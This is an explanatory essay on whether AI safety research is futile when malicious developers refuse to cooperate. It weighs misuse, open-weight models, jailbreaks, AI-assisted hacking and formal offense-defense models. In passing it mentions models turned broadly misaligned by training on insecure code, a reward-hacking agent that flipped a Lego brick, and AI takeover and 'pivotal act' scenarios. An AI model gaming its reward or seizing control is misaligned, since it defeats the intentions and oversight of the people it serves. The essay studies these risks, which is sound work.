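# Is AI safety research futile if malicious developers will not cooperate?

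## What the argument says and what it is about

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it deals with accidents, where a system does something that neither its builder nor its user wanted, and some deals with people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. Many of the field's methods, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or testing it before release, work only if the developer chooses to apply them. A common objection is that the people most likely to do terrible things with AI will never apply these methods, so the research is a waste of effort.

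### The everyday version

Outside academic papers, people usually make this objection briefly and with some exasperation. They argue that an AI can't set out to kill people unless a human builds it for that purpose and switches it on, and that this human won't care what safety researchers have written. Safety rules therefore bind only developers who meant no harm, and the clever people who write them would do more good by making AI useful. People use the same reasoning when they say gun laws are pointless because criminals ignore laws.

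A contributor to the online discussion *AI is thought to be alignable to nearly every task* notes that a "foundation model", the raw product of the first stage of training, has no leaning towards good or evil. Further training turns it into a polite assistant that refuses certain requests, but a developer can leave that training out. So nothing technical prevents someone from building an AI that is expert at planning crimes from the start. The same contributor also describes models that had already been trained to be helpful and ethical, but began to misbehave in many ways after further training on code full of security holes.

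Much of the argument is right, because nobody knows how to make a determined malicious developer install a safety measure. But the everyday version usually also assumes that AI becomes dangerous only when a malicious person makes it so. Anyone who thinks a well-meaning developer could lose control of a system has a reason to study safety, however many malicious developers there are.

### Futile, insufficient or harmful

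People argue that because hostile developers will ignore safety research, the research achieves nothing, does not achieve enough, or makes matters worse. They often make all three claims at once, although the claims need different evidence and lead to different advice.

Futility is the strongest claim and the hardest to establish, because a single good counterexample refutes it. If a company's filter blocks one would-be poisoner who has no other way to get the same help, the research behind the filter has had an effect without the poisoner's cooperation. Anyone defending futility has to show that such cases don't occur, or that they don't matter because someone worse will always get through.

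The claim that safety research is insufficient requires much less to be true. In the blog essay *The second system problem*, dynomight argues for it with a story. A careful builder solves the extremely hard problem of making an AI that would never hurt anyone, switches it on, and it works. A neighbour admires the result and builds another AI carelessly, and everyone dies. The careful builder's success did nothing to prevent this. Preventing it would take something else, perhaps regulation, secrecy, control of computing hardware or worldwide surveillance, and dynomight suspects that this is harder than the technical problem. The neighbour is careless but not malicious, so the argument doesn't depend on malicious developers.

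A safe AI could perhaps guard everyone against unsafe ones, but dynomight points out that many ways of making an AI safe also make it weaker. Developers might limit its abilities, let it only answer questions, or cut it off from the outside world, and a guardian with such limits would lose to a rival without them. That leaves some uncomfortable hopes: that the guardian forbids anyone to build another AI, that its head start is too long for anyone to catch up, or that making an AI safe does not reduce its effectiveness. The essay is about AI far more intelligent than people, and its argument is weaker if the second system is merely a good hacking tool. Its logic still holds, and it gives no reason to stop working on alignment. dynomight calls technical alignment "only the beginning of our problems", meaning that other work is needed too. *What about people misusing AI?*, a short answer on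 the educational site AISafety.info, reaches much the same conclusion. It compares AI to fire, which people can use to burn down a village on purpose but which can also spread by accident from cooking, so the world needs both coordination against bad actors and a solution to the alignment problem.

Some argue that safety research is harmful, because an AI that reliably does what its operator wants is a better tool for an operator who wants mass murder. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence, meaning future AI with broad, human-like abilities. It argues that such a system could cause a catastrophe by itself if it has the wrong goals, and that if it has the right ones, it creates a substantial risk that people will use it to cause one. The paper finds that methods could in principle reduce the first risk without raising the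 second, but that many current techniques and their foreseeable improvements plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. It recommends adding systems that withstand manipulation, methods for containing an AI whose goals may be wrong, and, especially, good governance.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises the related worry that people can deliberately misuse alignment methods. It still opposes halting the research, citing reported suicides linked to missing or faulty alignment in chatbots and arguing that criminals and terrorists would find models without safeguards much easier to use. Safety research can also lead to harm when only some laboratories adopt it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) suggests that money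 may lead reckless laboratories to reject even convincing safety research. Cautious laboratories have the same financial incentive, but their leaders' values keep them from acting on it.

This third claim is hard to reconcile with the first, because research that has no effect on hostile actors cannot also arm them. A critic who thinks alignment work gives murderers better weapons has conceded that the work makes a difference, and is arguing about which work to do.

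### Alignment, safeguards and what attackers exploit

Part of the confusion arises because people often use "alignment" to mean all of AI safety. In the narrow sense used here, it means making an AI system pursue the goals its developer intends. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it more loosely, as a tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms. They add that these humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Which humans are meant matters a great deal, because if a terrorist group builds a model that helps with its plans as intended, the model is aligned in the narrow sense but a disaster for everyone else.

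Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, and it can happen even when the system is aligned with its developer's goals. Developers who want to prevent misuse rely on safeguards, which are measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. A developer may train the model to refuse, use a separate filter to scan requests and answers, or check who its customers are. These safeguards require the developer's consent but not the user's, and the everyday version of the argument tends not to distinguish between users and developers.

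How much a safeguard can do depends on who holds the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers use the model through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard that people have learned to get around, or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently gives up these options, because copies run on private machines where nobody is watching. AISI also lists benefits of openness: users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own tasks, and some safety research needs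 direct access to the weights.

Several of the clearest tests of the futility argument come from computer security, which has its own vocabulary. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for instance to read files on someone else's computer. An exploit is a working method for using the flaw, and a patch is a change to the program that removes it. If an attacker knows about a flaw and the program's maker does not, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the "patch gap", the time between a patch's publication and its arrival on users' machines, when an attacker can study the patch to work out the flaw.

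Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy attack is relative to defense for a given kind of conflict, target and set of actors. According to Bengio and colleagues, when the balance shifts towards defenders, attacks take more resources or have less serious consequences. We have no reason to expect the same balance in every field. A software company can send a fix to all its customers over the internet, for example, while vaccines have to be delivered physically.

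### Who refuses, and how they get a model

Someone who wants to do harm with AI can train a model, steal one, download one or use a commercial service. The term "malicious developer" suggests training, which is by far the most demanding of these.

Training a model from scratch gives a malicious developer full control over it, and the model has no safeguards unless the developer adds them. But training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes enormous computing power. Bengio and colleagues mention announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. This puts frontier training out of reach of nearly everyone except states and large companies.

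Stealing a closed model means copying its weights from the developer's computers. The thief can then run and alter the model in private, much as anyone can with an open-weight model. This requires a serious break-in or an insider's help, so a state intelligence service is the most plausible thief. Distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger model's answers, can reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities without a break-in.

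Downloading a model is easy, and running it can be very cheap. AISI put the cost of one long simulated network attack, at advertised prices, at about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a rival Chinese model. Using a commercial service is even easier because it needs no hardware, but the user's requests pass through the developer's safeguards. People try to get around these safeguards with "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to defeat them, or by buying access from an illegal reseller.

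A hostile state could take any of these routes, and it is the only hostile actor with a realistic chance of training its own frontier model. Criminal groups mostly want money and have little reason to build what they can download or rent. A lone individual has the same options but less skill and money, so the concern is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. All of them count as hostile developers if they build, steal or modify AI to do harm. Someone who only types requests into a commercial chatbot is a hostile user, and the company that runs the chatbot can still limit what that person gets from it.

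Careless developers mean no harm, but skip safety work because it is costly or slow. Unlike a terrorist, they might change their ways if safety became cheaper or the law required it. They matter to the futility argument because their choices determine what hostile actors can obtain. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Z.ai's newer open-weight model can build complete, working cyberattacks by itself and was released without meaningful safeguards. They write for Anthropic, an American competitor of Z.ai, so their judgement of the safeguards calls for some caution. Their claim about the model's abilities has outside support. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking ability. Cooperative developers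 apply safeguards and share what they learn about misuse. Most safety methods are meant directly for them, yet people who make the everyday argument treat them as irrelevant.

The attackers seen so far seem more likely to use AI models built by others than to build their own. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed attackers' falling costs largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Such reports would probably miss a state that was quietly training its own model, but they suggest that ordinary crime using AI depends a good deal on decisions by developers who are not criminals.

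### The counter-question

In late 2026 those decisions gain little time. AISI estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, and Barry puts the gap at six to seven months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two frontier models that, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a well-secured simulated company network without human help in every completed run.

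It seems fair to grant the objection's main point, that some capable actors will never cooperate. The question is then whether defensive research, which does not need their cooperation, can keep pace with them. This research protects targets whatever an attacker decides to do. Examples include patching software and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can simply buy the makings of a dangerous virus.

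Protection of this kind can be possible in principle and still require people to give up too much. dynomight borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Treaties would fail in that world, but people could spread out. If Americans lived at the average density of the continental United States, 42.9 people per square kilometre, about 1,200 of them would be within the 3-kilometre heavy-damage radius of the country's most powerful warhead. Civilisation would survive the bomb, but it would have to give up its cities. dynomight doubts that even this would work against an AI much smarter than its victims, because the AI could look for a way around each precaution.

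Defenders are also worried about the nearer problem of AI-assisted hacking. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon expected attacks to grow while automated defenses struggled to keep up. Two months later the NCSC announced a rise in attacks, which fits that forecast. But Martin notes that the agency also said none of the weaknesses the attackers were exploiting was new. Defenders already knew about these weaknesses, and fixing them did not require the attackers' cooperation.

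## The futility argument step by step, and the replies to each step

People who make the futility argument rarely spell it out. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. At least one actor who is able to cause a catastrophe with AI will want to.
2. Safety research lowers the risk only where developers apply it.
3. The hostile actor will not apply it.
4. One such actor is enough for a catastrophe.

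Therefore safety research does not lower the risk of catastrophe.

The conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true. Let h be the chance that hostile actors cause a catastrophe in some period, and let c be the chance that everyone else causes one through accident or carelessness. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − h)(1 − c). Research that only cooperative developers use can lower c but not h, and each percentage point it cuts from c lowers the total risk by (1 − h) of a point. As long as the research lowers c at all, the benefit disappears only when h equals 1, which means a hostile actor is certain to succeed. The futility conclusion requires that certainty, whereas "one such actor is enough" usually means only that a single actor could cause a catastrophe.

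### Some capable actor will be hostile

It is hard to dispute that hostile actors exist. In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) mentions armed forces competing for autonomous weapons, governments that want to control their own populations, and criminal organisations. He adds less obvious candidates, such as mischievous teenagers and people who give an AI reckless instructions while drunk. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, worries about a small minority who would welcome AI overlords. He writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that such people might simply give an AI the goal of preserving itself.

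It is less clear how many of these people are capable of a catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung noted in 2025 that making a biological weapon takes laboratory skills and equipment that most people who would benefit from a chatbot's help cannot get. They expect this obstacle to disappear once AI can do everything a group of very capable humans can. So the premise is well supported for states and for the long run, but less so for a lone individual whose plan involves difficult physical work.

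### Safety research lowers risk only where developers apply it

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar make the best-known case for this premise in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an essay written before Google renamed its Bard chatbot. They use "model alignment" mostly to mean reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Companies use RLHF to make models helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests.

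They argue that this training is "pointless" against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. A government looking for zero-days can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group can pay someone to fine-tune an open model (train it a little further) until it stops refusing. Even a strictly enforced worldwide ban on new open models would come too late, because the existing ones are good enough for scams and disinformation. They conclude that we have to prepare for a world that contains unaligned models and defend what attackers would use them against, which means social media for disinformation and software for AI-assisted hacking.

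This does not show that safety research is futile. Narayanan and colleagues think RLHF made consumer chatbots possible. Before it, the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a" was enough to make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produce offensive stereotypes. They also think RLHF works against casual adversaries. A teenager who wants dozens of abusive messages to send to a classmate will use a ready-made product rather than install and modify an open model. The company behind the product can add further defenses, such as scanning for strings of text known to break the model's training. None of these defenses has to be perfect, and Narayanan and colleagues call alignment "extremely useful" as one layer among several.

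Parts of the essay are out of date. It described the open models of the time as good enough for scams and disinformation, which don't require frontier abilities. The open models of late 2026 are also good at hacking, which strengthens the essay's advice to defend the targets. Its claim that the cost of training was falling exponentially needs qualifying, because training a frontier model now costs far more than it did then.

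In a footnote they make a further, less convincing argument. They expect to face well-funded malicious users long before any AI goes rogue by itself, and since model alignment won't stop those users, they call it "moot" whether it would stop a rogue AI. But the two threats don't always require the same defenses. If a company protects its network from outside attackers but gives its own AI agent the passwords, the agent's goals still matter a good deal.

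The premise is therefore roughly right about training a model to refuse, but wrong about safety research as a whole. Defenders install software patches, for example, so patching does not require a malicious developer's cooperation.

### The hostile actor will not apply it

No poisoner will train his own model to refuse questions about poison, but if he rents or downloads someone else's model, he has to get past whatever safeguards its developer chose.

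Hostile developers also have reasons to want some safety research. An AI that ignores its owner is a danger to the owner, whatever the owner's morals. Bengio argues that neither the United States nor China would want the other to lose control of an AI, because borders would not contain it. He thinks the two governments could even work together on safety research, especially the kind that doesn't make AI more capable. An otherwise hostile government might therefore adopt methods for keeping control of its AI systems but reject any that limit what it does with them.

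### One such actor is enough

Two ideas from philosophy support this premise. One is the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people who all want the common good can each take a step that would affect everyone, such as publishing the genome of a dangerous virus. If each acts on personal judgement alone, the step happens more often than it should, because one person who underestimates the harm is enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

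Suppose publication would be a mistake, and each of 20 laboratories has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, compared with 5% for a single laboratory.

But this theory is about errors by well-meaning people. It explains how a careless developer might release something that 19 others had held back, but it doesn't apply to a terrorist, who hasn't misjudged the harm. It also gives a reason to do safety research, since well-meaning people can respond to evidence. If better testing cut each laboratory's chance of error from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of the 20 would publish would fall to about 18%.

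Some writers also dispute how far the curse extends. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw that affects every kind of agent, since someone who knows about the curse can allow for it by asking why nobody else has acted yet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general, and complains that people bring up the curse mainly when they want to stop someone else from acting.

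The other idea, Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", does involve malicious people. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, darker ones do more harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, and he thinks this may be partly luck.

The forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes the full hypothesis, which is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Another summary, *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, gives Bostrom's definitions. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts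 more than a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal that nearly everyone abhors, the world lacks strong global governance, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation if they could. The home-made nuclear bomb described earlier is Bostrom's example of a technology so destructive and easy to use that these few people would be enough to devastate civilisation. Yum notes that banning it would have meant, among other things, closing every university physics department.

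If advanced AI is a black ball, one hostile actor is enough, but the hypothesis doesn't establish whether it is one. Yum, who is pessimistic, says only that the AI systems he discusses may be a significantly darker shade than earlier technologies. Much depends on how destructive and how easy an attack is, and defensive research can change both. The hypothesis also allows for an exception, since Bostrom thinks that much stronger policing and global governance could stabilise a vulnerable world. Those remedies might be unbearable, but because they exist, the hypothesis supports the claim that technical safety research is insufficient, not that it is futile.

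A bleaker version of the premise is common among researchers who expect powerful AI to kill everyone by default. In their view, once the leading developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, perhaps five others will be able to within two years, and weaker groups will follow as computing gets cheaper. If the leader aligned its own system, or built only weak and harmless ones, someone else would cause the disaster a few months later. To prevent that, the leader would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop every other project. The usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which developers train AI. People who use this example mean to show how much power the act would take, and don't propose doing it.

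This resembles dynomight's story of the careless neighbour, but the pessimists conclude that alignment must be far better, not that research on it should be dismissed. A pivotal act requires an AI that is powerful enough to be lethal and reliable enough to trust. They also assume that no combination of lesser measures, such as early warning, better-defended computers and restrictions on chips, would hold off the next developer's AI. That may be true of an AI vastly more intelligent than people, but it is much less obvious for the systems that come before it.

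Optimists answer the premise by arguing that good people outnumber bad ones, so if everyone had a powerful AI, the good AIs would defeat the bad. Bengio replies that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI will behave well, and that numbers may not help against a first strike. An attacker could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, while the defenders still had to find a cure. Human attackers hesitate to use such weapons partly because they could catch the disease themselves, but an AI would not face that risk. Bengio says the outcome depends on the offense-defense balance, which researchers try to make precise with formal models of attack and defense.

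### What partial adoption achieves

Safety research can lower the overall risk even if some actors ignore it, contrary to the claim that one uncooperative actor spoils everything. If 50 actors each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. If 25 of them adopt safety methods that cut their own risk to 0.1% and the other 25 ignore the research, the chance falls to 1 − (0.99^25 × 0.999^25), or about 24%.

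| What happens | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts safety methods | 39.5% |
| Half the actors cut their risk to 0.1% | 24.1% |
| Half the actors cut their risk to zero | 22.2% |
| Half cut their risk to 0.1%, and defensive research halves the risk from the rest | 14.0% |

A yearly risk of 24% is appalling, but it is 15 percentage points lower than before, even though 25 developers refused to cooperate. The objection is partly right. Even if the cooperative half were perfectly safe, the risk would still be 22% (third row), so once these developers are fairly safe, making them safer barely lowers the risk further. The remaining gains are in work that makes it harder for the other 25 to do damage (last row).

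The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that all 50 actors are equally dangerous. If one of them were instead a determined attacker with a 90% chance of success each year, and the other 49 stayed at 1%, the total risk would be about 93.9%. It would fall only to 90.5% if all 49 adopted the safety methods. So the futility argument is nearly right if a single hostile actor is almost certain to succeed. Whether that is the case depends on the attackers and their targets, and can't be settled from the four premises.

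The result in the original example also depends on the actors' risks being independent. If a single event, such as the theft of one particular model, would lead all 50 actors to disaster at once, the total risk is only 1%. But adoption by half of them wouldn't reduce that risk, because the other half would still cause the catastrophe whenever the event happened. The example also assumes that adopting safety methods doesn't change anyone else's behaviour. But cautious developers might fall behind and leave reckless ones in the lead, or they might make the methods so cheap that some of the other 25 adopt them too.

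Finally, yearly risks accumulate. If nothing else changed, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 2.5 years without the safety methods and 4.1 years with them, and a catastrophe within a decade would be very likely either way. On these numbers, partial adoption would mostly delay a catastrophe, which is worthwhile if people use the time to reduce the remaining risk. Bengio argues, in reply to people who think it is too late to regulate AI, that "even just reducing the probability of catastrophes would be a win." He recommends layers of imperfect measures, because no single one will cover every case.

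### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

The argument that alignment research helps hostile developers has eight steps, and the first five are the ordinary case for the research. (1) People will build AIs that are very good at achieving goals, and (2) these goals may differ from what the designers wanted. (3) Uncontrolled AIs could therefore bring about terrible futures. (4) Alignment research tries to make this less likely or less severe, and (5) to that extent it improves our prospects. However, (6) malicious people could use a powerful and controllable AI to do terrible harm, or to impose their values for a very long time. (7) Alignment research makes controllable AI easier to build. So (8) it worsens our prospects in the futures that malicious people shape.

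This doesn't tell us whether alignment research is good or bad overall. How seriously someone takes the last step depends on how likely they think a human tyrant is compared with a runaway AI. One proposed solution is to build AIs that think critically about their own goals, as people do, and to use them for moral progress. They might notice injustices that we overlook, as earlier societies overlooked the wrong of slavery. A tyrant would have little use for an AI that might decide his plans were wicked, but he could take the research on obedient AI, which companies will pursue anyway, and leave out the moral reasoning. Nobody knows how to build such critical AIs yet, and some of them might turn out to resemble dictators themselves.

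Yum makes a similar argument about "language agents", which are AI systems built around a large language model, with their goals, plans and observations stored as ordinary sentences in text files. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had proposed them as a way to make alignment easier. Older methods train an AI by rewarding it according to a formula, and the AI may find a loophole. In one experiment, researchers wanted an artificial agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the red brick over. A language agent instead takes its goal in plain English, and people can read its plans.

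Yum accepts all this but argues that if language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions, they also make it easier to align AI with harmful ones, so more people will build harmful systems. He then argues, more tentatively, that the harm will probably outweigh the benefit. Some harms are irreversible, and no benefit guarantees humanity's survival. Criminals can use a new tool without the regulatory approval that a tool for detecting cancer needs. Damaging something is also generally easier than keeping it working. Yum doubts that developers can restrict language agents to responsible people, since software leaks and malicious people can pretend to be trustworthy. Even so, he does not say that we should avoid language agents entirely.

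The best reply comes from Kirk-Giannini, one of the two philosophers Yum was criticising. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, he agrees that there may be hard trade-offs between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, but he objects to Yum's comparison. He argues that we should judge an alignment method by how much it changes the chance of each outcome, compared with a world where AI progresses at its normal rate without that method. Yum's table of the results of aligned AI includes cancer detection among the good ones and mass surveillance among the bad. Most of these results will arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment, because they depend on progress in language models and computer vision.

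The table also leaves out the catastrophe that alignment is supposed to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alignment method cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 5%. If the two are equally bad, the method is well worth having. To support his pessimistic conclusion, Yum would have to show that the added risk of misuse outweighs the reduction in takeover risk. He says that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, and gives the example of a virtual assistant that made unhelpful remarks about the location of cheese. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear misalignment are worried about an advanced system that competently pursues a goal nobody intended. Neither philosopher has measured the probabilities, so their exchange establishes how to compare the risks but not whether alignment reduces the overall danger.

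Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hold that alignment can in principle avoid raising the risk of misuse, depending on whose goals the AI serves. An AI that serves the goals of a small group puts everyone else at risk, which would not happen if it served the goals of every being whose interests count morally. They also distinguish "static" alignment, where an AI's goals match its owner's at one moment, from "dynamic" alignment, where the AI adapts as the owner's goals change. A would-be dictator with a long and complicated plan needs the dynamic kind. An AI with only static alignment is harder to misuse in this way, but it may drift out of anyone's control.

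Doubts about current safety techniques start from the point that criminals also have little use for an AI that nobody can direct. RLHF can train a model towards almost any set of preferences. Representation engineering alters patterns of activity inside a running model, for instance to make it more honest, but the same procedure can make it less honest. Anyone who can prompt a model can try a jailbreak, while RLHF requires permission to train the model further and representation engineering requires access to its internal workings. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the access needed for all three.

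They call this assessment speculative, and it covers only a few techniques. Kirk-Giannini's question about the baseline applies here too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves say that companies have a financial incentive to make AI do what users want, so much of this obedience would probably exist without safety researchers. The research they recommend on withstanding manipulation seems to avoid the trade-off, because it gives a malicious user no obvious new power. The same is true of checks on who is buying access, legal liability for harm, and anything that slows a reckless race between developers.

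### Censors as customers

Governments and companies have already used alignment methods for purposes their inventors may not have wanted. In *Position*, the "censor's toolkit" paper mentioned earlier, Ball and Hackemann (2026) collect examples from each stage of building a chatbot. Chinese companies filter politically sensitive material out of training data. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions to check that a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of President Xi and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a separate filter caught it.

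The paper also gives private-sector examples. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's chatbot, Grok, and its political tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. This kind of control is easy to apply but can go badly wrong, as some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler.

These cases count against the claim that hostile actors never adopt safety methods. The same steps train a model to refuse questions about bombs or about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann consider a libertarian conclusion, that researchers should stop improving alignment and treat jailbreaks as "freedom insurance", like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. They reject it because jailbreaks would also help criminals. Another reply is that censors don't depend on alignment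 research, since they can ban foreign models outright, as China has done. The research still helps them, though, and a quietly slanted answer is harder to notice than a missing website.

Several of the paper's remedies work without the censor's agreement. Outsiders can test a model for suppressed facts and political bias even if its developer tells them nothing. Keeping many competing models available lets people switch to a different one, at least in countries that allow it.

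### The doomed climber

The most radical argument in this family involves no hostile actors. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne ask us to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety measure, but here it would only let her climb higher and fall further, so it would be kinder to refuse.

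They think AI may be in the same position. Suppose a serious failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen eventually. Suppose also that more powerful AI can be expected to cause worse failures, and that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. Then safety measures make the expected outcome worse, and we shouldn't take them.

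The authors give three reasons to expect safety to fail eventually. First, it depends on fallible people, such as regulators and programmers. Second, near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve because it requires ever more precision, whereas causing damage requires none. Third, even if AI becomes equally good at protecting people and harming them, the balance will fluctuate, and one moment when protection falls behind is enough for failure. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but the later Luthor gets his one chance, the more he can destroy.

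The argument depends heavily on looking only at the first failure. The paper discusses a counterexample in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total number of deaths falls by 2,000. The paper accepts that we should save the village but doubts that AI is like this, partly because a small early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one. That is possible, but it fits poorly with the paper's reply to people who hope that we will learn from failures, which is that human institutions learn too slowly to keep up.

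Safety measures might also help in ways that the climber's chalk does not. They could give people time to develop better defenses or to decide against building the most dangerous systems, just as a climber who can stop on a ledge isn't certain to fall. Cappelen and colleagues would be right if failure were certain and every delay made it worse, but nobody has shown either.

They make an exception for measures that limit the damage. They don't object to developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to spread, provided this doesn't encourage people to build more powerful AI faster. They also say that fixing handles to the cliff could be "a great idea", because the climber could grab one while falling. They doubt that such measures could prevent a final catastrophe, since some damage can't be undone and the people in charge of repairs are fallible too. But they leave the case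 for defensive research against smaller disasters before then largely intact.

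## Formal models of whether defense can keep pace

AI can help attackers find flaws in software and help defenders fix them, so it isn't obvious which side gains when AI improves. Several researchers have studied the question with simple mathematical models. The models show what the answer depends on, though they can't predict real attacks.

### More investment on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, begin with a "contest success function", a tool that economists use to study conflict:

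E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, measured in money, soldiers or hours of work. S is a measure of the attacker's success, such as the area of land captured, and E[S] is its expected value, the average over many attempts. F is the rule that turns the two investments into a result, and it differs for each kind of conflict.

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the offense-defense balance may change as both sides spend more. Earlier writers usually summed it up as one ratio, such as 3 to 1 if an invader had to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spent $1 million. That assumes $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. But an army can walk around a wall that covers half a border, while it has to fight through one that covers all of it. An attacker may therefore need far more than twice the budget to beat a defender who spends twice as much.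 Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is France's Maginot Line, which didn't extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" concludes that when both sides invest more in a ground war, or in hunting for zero-days, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. While defenses are thin, extra resources help attackers exploit places the defender has left uncovered, which the paper calls "gap exploitation". Eventually the defender covers nearly everything and the attacker runs out of gaps, which the paper calls "defensive saturation".

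For zero-days, the whole model fits on one line:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the number of flaws in the defender's software. A and D are the efforts that the attacker and the defender put into looking for them, in units that each find one flaw on average. S is the number of zero-days the attacker ends up with. The expression min(N, A) is the smaller of N and A, because nobody can find more flaws than exist. So the formula multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws, it gives these results:

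| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.4 |

When both sides search equally hard, the attacker gains most if each side finds half the flaws, and gains nothing once the defender finds them all. The last two rows show that the outcome also depends heavily on who searches harder.

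These averages are less reassuring if an attacker needs only one success. Suppose each side finds exactly eight of the ten flaws, at random. The attacker has no zero-day only if both sides miss the same two flaws, which has a 1 in 45 chance. The attacker therefore has at least one zero-day about 98% of the time, and still 90% of the time if each side finds nine. In this model, a defender who can't tolerate a single zero-day has to find nearly every flaw.

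Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as an increase in both A and D. On that view, AI helps attackers until the tools let defenders find most of their own flaws, and then it helps defenders. They called the short-term effect ambiguous. At the time, people could still find flaws that automated tools missed.

### When the assumptions fail

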